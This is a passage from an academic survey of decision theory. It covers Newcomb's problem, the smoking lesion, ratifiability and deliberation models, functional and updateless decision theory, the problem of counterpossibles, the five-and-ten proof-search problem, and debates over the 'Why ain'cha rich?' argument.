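2. The agent can tell whether she has the urge.
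3. If she has it, she should already think that she probably has the lesion. If she doesn't, she should think that she probably doesn't.
4. Once she has taken the urge into account, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion or the cancer.
5. Her probability of cancer is then the same for both acts, so smoking is worth $1,000 more.

For example, an agent who feels the urge to smoke and regards it as a sure sign of the lesion puts her chance of cancer at 99% whatever she does. Refraining is then worth $10,000 to her, and smoking is worth $11,000.

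The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases without a noticeable urge. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A person who knows what she believes and wants therefore already has whatever evidence the act would give her about that cause. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle".

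The same reasoning applies to the predictor. If the traits behind the forecast influence the agent's choice only through beliefs and desires that she knows she has, she learns nothing new about the opaque box from her choice. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000 under Jeffrey's formula. Eells and Jeffrey were content with this result because they wanted evidential decision theory to give the same answer as causal decision theory.

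Ahmed uses the tickle defence for the smoking lesion but does not extend it to Newcomb's problem, where he takes one box. These positions are consistent if a smoker knows her own urges, while a predictor's success depends on something the agent cannot find by introspection, as Neal's conditions for a well-posed problem require.

Some critics dispute the defence even in the lesion case. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, so that smoking could still be evidence of the gene for an agent who knows her desires. Ahmed answers that the agent's real option is then to try to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this answer but questions the assumption that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Decision theory asks her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so without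 knowing what they are.

Schwarz constructs a case in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent has only a slight desire to smoke and fears cancer much more, so she doesn't have the gene. But she doesn't know her own desires well enough to infer this. She believes that every carrier smokes, so refraining would be excellent evidence that she lacks the gene, and according to evidential decision theory she should refrain. Schwarz is not fully sure that the case is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence works only for agents who know their own desires well.

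Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory, but they think the lesion case is an unfair test of it. In a population of evidential agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The example therefore requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires and doesn't realize that the people around her decide differently from her. They recommend that philosophers abandon it.

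### Ratifiability

Jeffrey concluded from Newcomb's problem that the act with the highest value on his formula is not always the one to choose. In the second edition of his book he added a test, which the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes as choosing for the person one expects to be once one has chosen. The agent discards every act that would no longer look best if she were sure of doing it, then chooses among the remaining acts, which Jeffrey called ratifiable.

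Skyrms makes the test precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she were sure of doing A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With a 99% accurate predictor the figures are:

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| If she is sure she will take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
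| If she is sure she will take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Only two-boxing passes the test, but the test relies on states that the agent's acts cannot influence, and Skyrms points out that identifying those states requires causal judgement. Jeffrey therefore reaches the causal answer using the causal information he had hoped to do without.

Ratifiability does not make the two theories agree in every case, either. Skyrms imagines a Nice Demon who never errs and rewards an agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 unit for Act 1 and 2 units for Act 2. The agent is 90% sure that the demon predicted Act 1. Both acts are ratifiable, because the demon will reward whichever one she is sure of doing. Jeffrey's formula values them at 1 and 2, which favors Act 2. The causal formula gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for Act 2, which favors Act 1. More deliberation doesn't remove the conflict.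 As the agent becomes certain of Act 1, the causal values approach 1 and 0, while the evidential values stay at 1 and 2. Here the evidential recommendation looks better, since an agent who follows it will collect 2 units.

### How deliberation might end

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that careful deliberation would give the agent enough self-knowledge to break the correlation. Skyrms tested this assumption with a model, which Huttegger reconstructs. The agent begins with some probability that she will take both boxes. She raises it while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and lowers it while one-boxing does. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

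If deliberation leaves the gap unchanged, she ends up taking one box. Skyrms instead assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. An undecided agent then starts with a large gap and leans towards one box, but the gap narrows as she becomes surer and reaches 0.001 before she is certain. Beyond that point two-boxing would look better, so she gets stuck, almost sure of taking one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on both boxes only if she starts out nearly certain of taking them.

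Eells replied that an agent under pressure to act would avoid such indecision. Huttegger objects that this reply adds an attitude toward time pressure that is not part of the agent's preferences, which makes it a new decision theory rather than a defence of the old one.

His own solution is to let the agent keep thinking. At Skyrms's sticking point the two acts have equal value, but the gap is still 0.001, so her choice would be evidence about what is in the box. She has no good reason to stop there. In Huttegger's models the gap keeps closing, however strongly she leans either way, and once closed it stays closed. When it falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act. She may lean towards one box for a while, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

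In the simplest of these models, the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing must sum to one. The agent therefore ends up believing that the box has a 50% chance of holding the million, which is a strange belief to hold when the predictor is good. Huttegger shows that the agent still takes both boxes when the two probabilities can vary separately. With one further assumption, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

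The two theories agree in Newcomb's problem if reflection eventually reveals all the evidence that the agent's choice would give her. Huttegger connects this with what he calls acting with integrity, which means choosing purely on the basis of one's beliefs, values and accepted decision rule. The agreement can fail if she thinks that hidden factors also affect her choice, or that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. For the theories to agree, the probability she gives to the million need not be the same whichever choice she makes, but with the usual prizes the difference must be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Any human being would find this condition hard to meet, so a person who follows Jeffrey's formula could easily still have reason to take one box.

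Lewis had made a similar complaint about the tickle defence. He agreed that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that philosophers should compare the best version of each theory, and that causal decision theory also makes heavy demands, such as weighing every relevant causal hypothesis. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare ideals, but it is less help to someone facing the boxes who doesn't fully understand her own mind.

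### When the agent is sure what she will do

The probability of a state given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that she won't perform the act, this means dividing by zero, so the act's evidential value is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Wolfgang Spohn, illustrate the problem with a choice between $1 and $100. If an evidential agent is certain that she will take the $1, she cannot evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Causal decision theorists avoid this problem because they can suppose an act without conditioning on it.

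The standard reply is that nobody should be completely certain of her own acts, since a cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this reply into a new problem. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse the agent's choice, and if it does, she will need a hospital check-up costing $1,000. Suppose she believes that she always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then be evidence of a ray, and she would expect to end up $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. Her belief is also accurate, because it leads her to take the $1 whenever no ray strikes.

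An evidentialist can point out that this belief has to be extreme. Taking the $1 has the higher value only if a ray would explain more than about 10% of the times she took the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a billion, she must put the chance of choosing the $100 for ordinary reasons below about nine in a billion. An agent who has not yet compared $1 with $100 is not justified in being so sure that she won't choose the $100 for ordinary reasons.

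Ahmed's answer to van Fraassen suggests another reply. If the ray interferes between the agent's decision and the movement of her hand, she chooses only to try to take the $100, and trying is not evidence of a ray. This doesn't help if the ray changes the decision itself. Requiring ratifiability would also rule out the $1, because an agent who was sure of taking it would think she had almost certainly escaped the ray and would do better with the $100. But that comparison relies on the causal judgement that her choice does not affect cosmic rays.

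Some philosophers, including Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating. If they are right, the self-fulfilling belief cannot arise, but an evidentialist who agreed with them would have to give up part of Jeffrey's system, in which acts have probabilities like any other proposition. Evidentialists who keep that system still need to explain what an agent should believe about her choice before she makes it. Even a good explanation may not be enough, because Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmail case in which, they argue, an evidential agent pays even though she knows herself perfectly.

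## Choosing the output of a decision procedure: functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, a combination that neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives in its standard form. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results. A predictor who models her accurately computes the same function, so she compares a world where the function returns "one box" and the predictor foresaw this with one where it returns "both boxes" and the predictor foresaw that.

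Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Levinstein and Soares presented it in The Journal of Philosophy, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), as an answer to counterexamples to both standard theories. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) explains that FDT usually gives the same advice as causal decision theory. The two can differ when something other than the agent runs or models her decision procedure.

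The prisoner's dilemma with a twin is a simple example. An agent who follows FDT reasons that she and her twin are going through the same steps and so will reach the same conclusion. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. She prefers the first result, so she cooperates. An evidential agent also cooperates, but only because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

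### Timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In 2009 Wei Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory" there, proposing what became updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent regards itself as a program and considers what would happen if the program gave a certain output everywhere it runs. It chooses a policy, which is a rule assigning an act to every possible observation, and it picks the one that looks best given its beliefs before any observation. In comparing policies, it still considers situations that conflict with what it has since observed.

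Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he wrote up in 2010, is closer to causal decision theory. It keeps the causal graph but adds a node for the result of the agent's abstract computation, and the agent chooses as if she were setting that node. Unlike a UDT agent, she first updates her beliefs on what she has seen. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and reports that FDT was developed largely in unpublished conversations. The 2017 formula selects an act given what the agent has observed, although Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy.

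Academic philosophers had reached similar conclusions through other arguments. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Christopher Meacham's 2010 paper on binding considered agents who keep to the plan they would have chosen at the outset. David Gauthier defended related ideas in 1994. FDT adds a claim about why the agent's act and the prediction are correlated.

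### Two calculators

If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be almost certain that the other shows the same number, even if the machines have different designs and neither can affect the other. Both displays depend on the answer to the sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, as these calculators do, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function.

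The calculators would agree even without a common cause, such as the engineers who worked out how to build them. A calculator made by humans would agree with one built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

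Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. Suppose the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A predictor might represent the agent with a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the representation always chooses what she chooses. If the representation is flawed, the dependence between the two choices is weaker but still there. Similarly, two calculators working on the same problem are slightly less certain to agree because a cosmic ray might strike a circuit in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, or whether mathematical objects exist in any deeper sense.

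### The formula

Causal and functional decision theory can both use interventions on Pearl's graphs. The theories differ over which variable the agent sets:

- Causal decision theory maximises E(payoff | do(act = a))
- Functional decision theory maximises E(payoff | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is her graph. For a causal agent, G shows what causes what, but for an FDT agent it must also show what depends on the outputs of mathematical functions. FDT(P, G, x) inside the "do" is a variable in her model that stands for FDT's output given her probabilities, graph and observations.

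This makes the formula refer to itself, since the agent's model contains a variable for the procedure that is using the model. That causes no paradox, because she can include a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The difference between the two graphs in Newcomb's problem is small but decisive:

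| | Causal decision theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What lies behind both the act and the prediction | The agent's predisposition | The output of her decision function |
| What she sets when she compares options | Her physical act | The output of her decision function |
| What changes as a result | The act and the payoff | The act, the prediction, the contents of the opaque box and the payoff |
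| Chance of a full box if she supposes one-boxing | p | 99% |
| Chance of a full box if she supposes two-boxing | p | 1% |

With these probabilities, FDT gives the same values as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the evidential agent's value for one box, but this is a slip.)

An FDT agent who has followed this argument is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is about 99% sure that the opaque box contains the million. This doesn't give her a reason to change her mind and take the extra $1,000 as well, because her confidence depends on her function returning "one box". To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function returns "both boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

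The theories also treat observations differently. A causal agent updates her probabilities on what she sees and then sets her act. In the FDT formula, what an agent sees determines which variable she sets: the output of her function for that observation. This difference has no effect when the box is opaque, but it leads to different advice when the agent can see what the predictor did. All three theories agree when an act is correlated only with things it causes, as in most everyday decisions.

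### Why the same rule recommends smoking

Causal theorists treat one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem as the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function but the cancer does not, because a predictor reasons about what she will do and a lesion doesn't.

They support this by imagining that someone offers a causal agent contracts in advance. She would gladly sign a contract to take one box, but not one to give up smoking, because giving up smoking would do nothing for her health. Even by causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that could matter to a decision. A causal theorist can accept this and reply that the difference matters only to someone who can still sign such a contract.

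In the FDT graph for the lesion case, no path leads from the function's output to the lesion or the cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore the same whichever output the agent supposes, and smoking is worth $1,000 more. She doesn't need the tickle defence or a test of ratifiability to conclude that she should smoke.

But this solution makes the right choice depend on how the predictor works, whereas an evidential agent needs to know only how accurate the forecasts are. Neal's predictor relies on how often people in each category take one box. If those people decide in much the same way as the agent, the forecast depends partly on her function. If they decide by some unrelated process, the forecast is only correlated with her choice, much as the lesion is with smoking. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, even though Neal's predictor is right 77% of the time.

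Real cases may lie between these extremes, because no two people reason in exactly the same way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT would need a theory of how similar two algorithms are. Without one, FDT's recommendations are clear for perfect copies and detailed simulations, but much less definite for fellow prisoners, friends and predictors who rely on rough generalisations.

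### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

If FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must suppose that the function returns something it could not possibly return, which philosophers call a counterpossible. An agent using causal decision theory must also suppose things that turn out to be false, but these are possible, since a person who takes one box could have taken both.

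Yudkowsky and Soares say that the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Schwarz thinks the problem is much more serious. He reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result is not divisible by any of those primes, so there must be another prime, which contradicts the supposition. In such proofs, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, even a contradiction.

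In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then it is true both that the opaque box would be empty if the function returned "both boxes" and that it would hold a million. The agent would have no way to compare her options.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under such a supposition. When the agent supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that it doesn't. She is then certain of some claims and also certain that something they imply is false, which breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can use a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

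Schwarz adds that nobody has explained what else would change under such a supposition. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, would 6288 + 1049 still be 7337, or would it be 7338? Similarly, if FDT gave a different answer in one decision problem, it might also give different answers in others. An agent could then choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. The supposition also covers everyone who follows FDT, past and present, and he uses this in a case where a man's choice about having children seems to bear on whether his own father had any.

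Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "if". They often write as though an agent who took one box would find a million in it. Suppose the box is empty. In ordinary English, an agent who took it would get an empty box, although Schwarz allows that with a very reliable predictor there is also a reading on which she would get the million. If Yudkowsky and Soares mean their claim literally, they disagree with Gibbard and Harper about which conditionals are true, and FDT is a version of the causal theory as its founders conceived it. Schwarz advises them to discuss only what would happen if FDT gave a different output, not what would happen if the agent acted differently. This is good advice, but it leaves the theory entirely dependent on counterpossibles.

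### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this criticism. They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, were false. Either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, so mathematicians can evidently reason from a supposition that may be impossible. An FDT agent also has less to work out, since she only needs to know how a forecast would change if her function had a different output. People often notice when someone is predicting them, and work out what this means for their choices without any theory of counterpossibles.

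The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so they are exploring a possibility they haven't ruled out. But an agent who has just worked out that FDT recommends one box must suppose something she has good reason to believe is false. The point about everyday reasoning is better, though it shows only that people have a useful habit. People who reason this way might be thinking about the kind of person they are, and it is possible to be a different kind of person.

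Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, argues that the difficulty is philosophical and probably has no solution. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), posted on 26 October, she applies this argument only to the 2017 formula, not to timeless or updateless decision theory or to evidential versions that use logical facts. Her title alludes to the fable in which mice agree that the cat should wear a bell, but none can say how to put it on.

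She starts from a consistent formal theory of arithmetic that can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, stops and returns this answer". Standard arithmetic meets these conditions. She then defines "computational logical counterfactuals", which concern what would be true if a program behaved differently than it does. The problem is that if an agent's program returns "one box", the theory can prove that it does. Adding the assumption that the program returns "both boxes" then produces a contradiction, from which standard logic lets us derive anything about the contents of the box.

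Taylor concludes that these counterfactuals do not exist and that asking for them is not a well-posed problem. FDT needs them, so in her view nobody can adequately formalise it. She also makes the weaker claim that finding the right counterfactuals is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, which she thinks should already worry FDT's supporters. She made related criticisms in 2020, and Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, briefly criticised logical counterfactuals in 2019.

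The contradiction rules out the simplest approach, which is to add the false supposition to arithmetic and see what follows. A supporter could answer that causal counterfactuals also conflict with known facts, and that people handle them by deciding which facts to give up. Elga's case of the agent asked about deterministic physics shows that this choice isn't always easy for causal theorists either. But we can often test a causal counterfactual about a switch by moving the switch, or a similar one, and watching what happens, whereas nobody can change the answer to a sum to see what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Pearl showed how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

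It is therefore unclear where an agent's graph should come from. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the function to the prediction because the story says that the predictor models the agent. This seems right, but they have to draw the arrow before they can apply the formula. In a less clear case, two people could draw different graphs and reach opposite recommendations, and we currently have no general method for deciding who is right.

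### Supposing a different procedure instead

One way to avoid impossible suppositions is to let the agent imagine that she uses a different procedure. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He favours causal decision theory, but thinks FDT's supporters can solve the problem of counterpossibles.

The phrase "my decision procedure" can name the particular function that the agent in fact uses, whose outputs are fixed by logic, or it can be a description, like "my home town", which would have picked out a different place if she had grown up elsewhere. On the second reading, the supposition "my decision procedure returns both boxes" could have been true, because she could have had a different procedure. Schwarz had likewise wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares did not ask the agent to suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both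 boxes.

Kocurek argues that this is enough for FDT's main recommendations. If the agent had a two-boxing procedure, the predictor would probably have detected it and left the opaque box empty, so she should take one box. Having a different procedure would not have changed whether she has the lesion, so she should smoke. Counterpossibles arise only if she is certain which function she uses and holds that fixed while supposing a different output. Few people know their own minds that well, but an artificial agent with access to its source code might, and MIRI developed FDT with such agents in mind.

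Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and rejected it because the predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent actually uses. The agent would therefore have to imagine the predictor treating that function as though it behaved like a different one, which is the original problem again. This reply doesn't seem to work against Kocurek's reading. If the agent had used a different procedure, the predictor would have examined a different sort of agent and adjusted its forecast, which is entirely possible.

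The reply is stronger in the case of twins. Suppose that two agents with no contact happen to use the same procedure, like the human and alien calculators. If one had used a different procedure, the other would presumably have kept the old one. On Kocurek's reading, the first agent then has no reason to expect the second to cooperate if she does, whereas on the original version of FDT she has one. The counterpossible may be unnecessary when a predictor has studied the agent, but it matters when two copies have no such connection. Without it, FDT is close to causal decision theory applied to the agent's procedure, which was in place before the forecast, instead of to her act.

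Kocurek also defends the original version. Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles, including some that use impossible worlds and others that add mathematical facts to causal graphs. In reply to Schwarz's worry about probabilities, he distinguishes the language an agent uses to suppose something from the language a theorist uses to describe her. When she supposes something impossible, the theorist can describe her as temporarily giving words such as "not" or "and" a different meaning. The rules of probability can still hold in the theorist's language, where the words keep their usual meaning.

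This may rescue coherence, but the agent still does not know what to expect in the opaque box, because the forecast would change with her function's output under only some of the many ways to reinterpret her words. Kocurek admits that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context and that he has no complete theory. He suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial which graphs earn them the most in typical situations. But even if an agent succeeded this way, that would not show that the graph it had learned was correct.

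Some supporters are content with this kind of practical success. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, grants that FDT may have problems with its definitions, but argues that people can build well-defined variants that do what the theory attempted. This would make FDT a family of methods for particular kinds of problem, which is more modest than a single rule for all rational choice.

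### Learning from one's own output

Another repair replaces the intervention with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent compares the payoff she expects given that her function returns "one box" with the payoff she expects given that it returns "both boxes". While deliberating, she can treat the function's output as an unknown fact, like the hundredth digit of a number she hasn't finished calculating. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing again has the higher expected payoff, by $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this as an evidential version of FDT, and Taylor's criticism is not aimed at it.

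This version has the same difficulty as Jeffrey's theory with acts the agent is certain she won't perform. Once she is certain that her function returns "one box", she can't condition on its returning "both boxes". The usual reply, that a cosmic ray might interfere with her choice, doesn't help here, because a ray can change what her body or brain does but not what the mathematical function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares did not adopt this version, because there is no accepted definition of probability conditional on a false logical statement.

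### Proof search and the five-and-ten problem

Researchers who work on updateless decision theory have also tried to do without probabilities. They imagine an agent that is a computer program and knows both its own code and the code of the world around it. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I return this act, I get this payoff", then performs the act with the highest proven payoff.

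This can work well in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, the agent may be able to prove that returning "one box" leads to $1,000,000 and returning "both boxes" leads to $1,000. It then takes one box. The proofs use the fact that the predictor and the agent run the same program, so the agent needs no separate account of subjunctive dependence.

But the method can fail in a much easier problem. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement that gives a payoff for each bill, and acts on the first such proof it finds. Consider this statement, which we can call S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0." S looks plainly false, but the agent may be able to prove it:

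1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that this is the first relevant proof the agent finds.
2. The agent then takes the $5, because S gives it the higher payoff.
3. The first half of S is true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the agent's code.
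6. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. The proof is correct, and S is true in the logician's sense of "if". The agent's mistake is to use that kind of "if" to decide what to do. This is the five-and-ten problem. Whether a particular program makes this mistake depends on the order in which it searches for proofs and how long it searches, but a sound method of choosing between two bills shouldn't depend on either.

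The agent never discovers its mistake, because it never takes the $10. This resembles the case of an evidential agent that is so sure it will take $1 that it never takes $100. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) presents the same difficulty as a fictional legal dispute. A delivery robot that promises the shortest route takes an hour to bring a pizza. The customer shows the court a route that would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot replies that it believes this route would have taken six hours. If the robot is deterministic, it could not have taken the other route, so the court has no actual delivery to check either claim against.

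One proposed fix makes the agent first check whether it can prove that it will not perform some act. If it finds such a proof, it immediately performs that act. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would then take it. This blocks the simple route to S, in which the second half is true only because the agent provably won't take the $10. But the guarantee is clearest for an idealised agent that can check every possible proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and it could still act on a misleading proof that it finds before one that triggers the rule.

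The fix also works by keeping the agent from knowing what it will do, whereas the original formula was supposed to let an agent that is almost sure of its choice still ask what would have followed from another one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they can't yet explain how to do this in general, but they defend the theory, mainly because they expect agents that follow it to get more of what they want.

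## Does ending up richer show that a choice was rational?

Most people who defend one-boxing, whatever their theory, eventually point out that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. They have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. How much it proves depends on why one-boxers are richer and what counts as doing well.

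### Two versions of the argument

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), sets out the argument in two ways. The first uses expected returns:

1. One-boxing has the higher expected return. If the predictor is 90% accurate, it returns $900,000 on average, and two-boxing returns $101,000.
2. A choice is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher expected return.
3. So one-boxing is the only rational choice.

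The trouble is the second premise. "Expected return" here means the average payoff given the act, which is Jeffrey's formula again, so the premise assumes that evidential decision theory is true. Wells thinks a second version is fairer to one-boxers:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow evidential decision theory end up richer on average than agents who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation is that the evidential theory gives rational advice and the causal theory gives irrational advice.
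3. So the evidential theory gives rational advice in this problem and the causal theory does not.

Both sides accept the first premise, which follows from the description of the problem. They disagree about the second.

### Different boxes for different people

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causal reply in 1978, and Lewis and Joyce endorsed it. One-boxers are richer because nearly all of them find $1 million in the opaque box, while nearly all two-boxers find it empty. Whatever that box contains, taking both boxes gets all the money available, and taking only the opaque one leaves $1,000 behind.

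Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers then get rich, but their choice seems irrational, because they got the million for their eye color and gave up $1,000 by leaving the other box. Newcomb's predictor might similarly rely on a brain scan for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that one-boxers would then be rich because of that property rather than the quality of their decisions.

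Bluecomb shows that average wealth alone proves little, but an evidentialist can accept that and still distinguish Bluecomb from Newcomb's problem. People in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, and among those who know they have green eyes, those who take both boxes do better. Evidential decision theory therefore also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem, people with exactly the same evidence do much better if they take one box. The causal theorist has to insist that even these people differ in a way that matters, because they face different boxes.

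In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis looked for the reverse of Newcomb's problem, a case in which a predictor richly rewards choices that are irrational by evidential standards. He concluded that such a case is contradictory. If the predictor convincingly announces a reward for a certain choice, that choice becomes excellent news, and evidential decision theory recommends it.

Others have questioned whether two-boxers really lack the opportunity to get rich. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, borrows an example from the debate about free will. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip can detect a pattern that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for McCain, and if the pattern appears, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples say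 that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black had made sure that he couldn't.

Ahmed then turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede a decision to press M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Nothing prevented him from pressing M, and Black had made sure that nobody could press M without getting the million. So Jones had an opportunity to make a million, and he can't blame his smaller payoff on the lack of one.

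The argument is conditional, as Ahmed says. A causal theorist can reject it by denying that Black removed any opportunity in the voting case. She could also say that Jones couldn't have pressed M without the pattern in his brain, but this is an awkward defence of two-boxing because it suggests that Jones had no real choice.

### Wells's coin toss

Wells thinks that wealth can be a sign of rationality if everyone has the same opportunities. He constructs a case that meets this condition and argues that evidential agents do worse in it.

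A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for a pointless payment of $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and sets a light:

| | The box contains the cheque | The box contains the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: she takes it for free | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
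| Forecast: she buys it | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before she decides about the box, or she can pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

If the predictor never errs, evidential decision theory gives the two choices these values, before any fee:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| She sees that the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
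| She has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, if the light is on and she buys the box, the predictor must have forecast that she would. Given that forecast, an invoice would have turned the light off, so the box must contain the cheque, and she nets $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, which lowers the expected value to $2,667. Her choice is evidence about the box because the light depends on both the forecast and the contents. The two are otherwise independent, but once she has seen the light, learning about one gives her information about the other.

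An evidential agent who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees. She can work this out beforehand, so she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she looks. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. A causal agent looks at the light and takes the box for free, because its contents are settled and paying $3,000 won't improve them. She gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the evidential agent still behaves this way if the predictor is 99% accurate.

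A fair coin determines what is in the box before the predictor does anything, so the causal agents had no better chance of a good box. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is false. An FDT agent should do as well as the causal agent here, because the output of her decision function can't change the coin toss.

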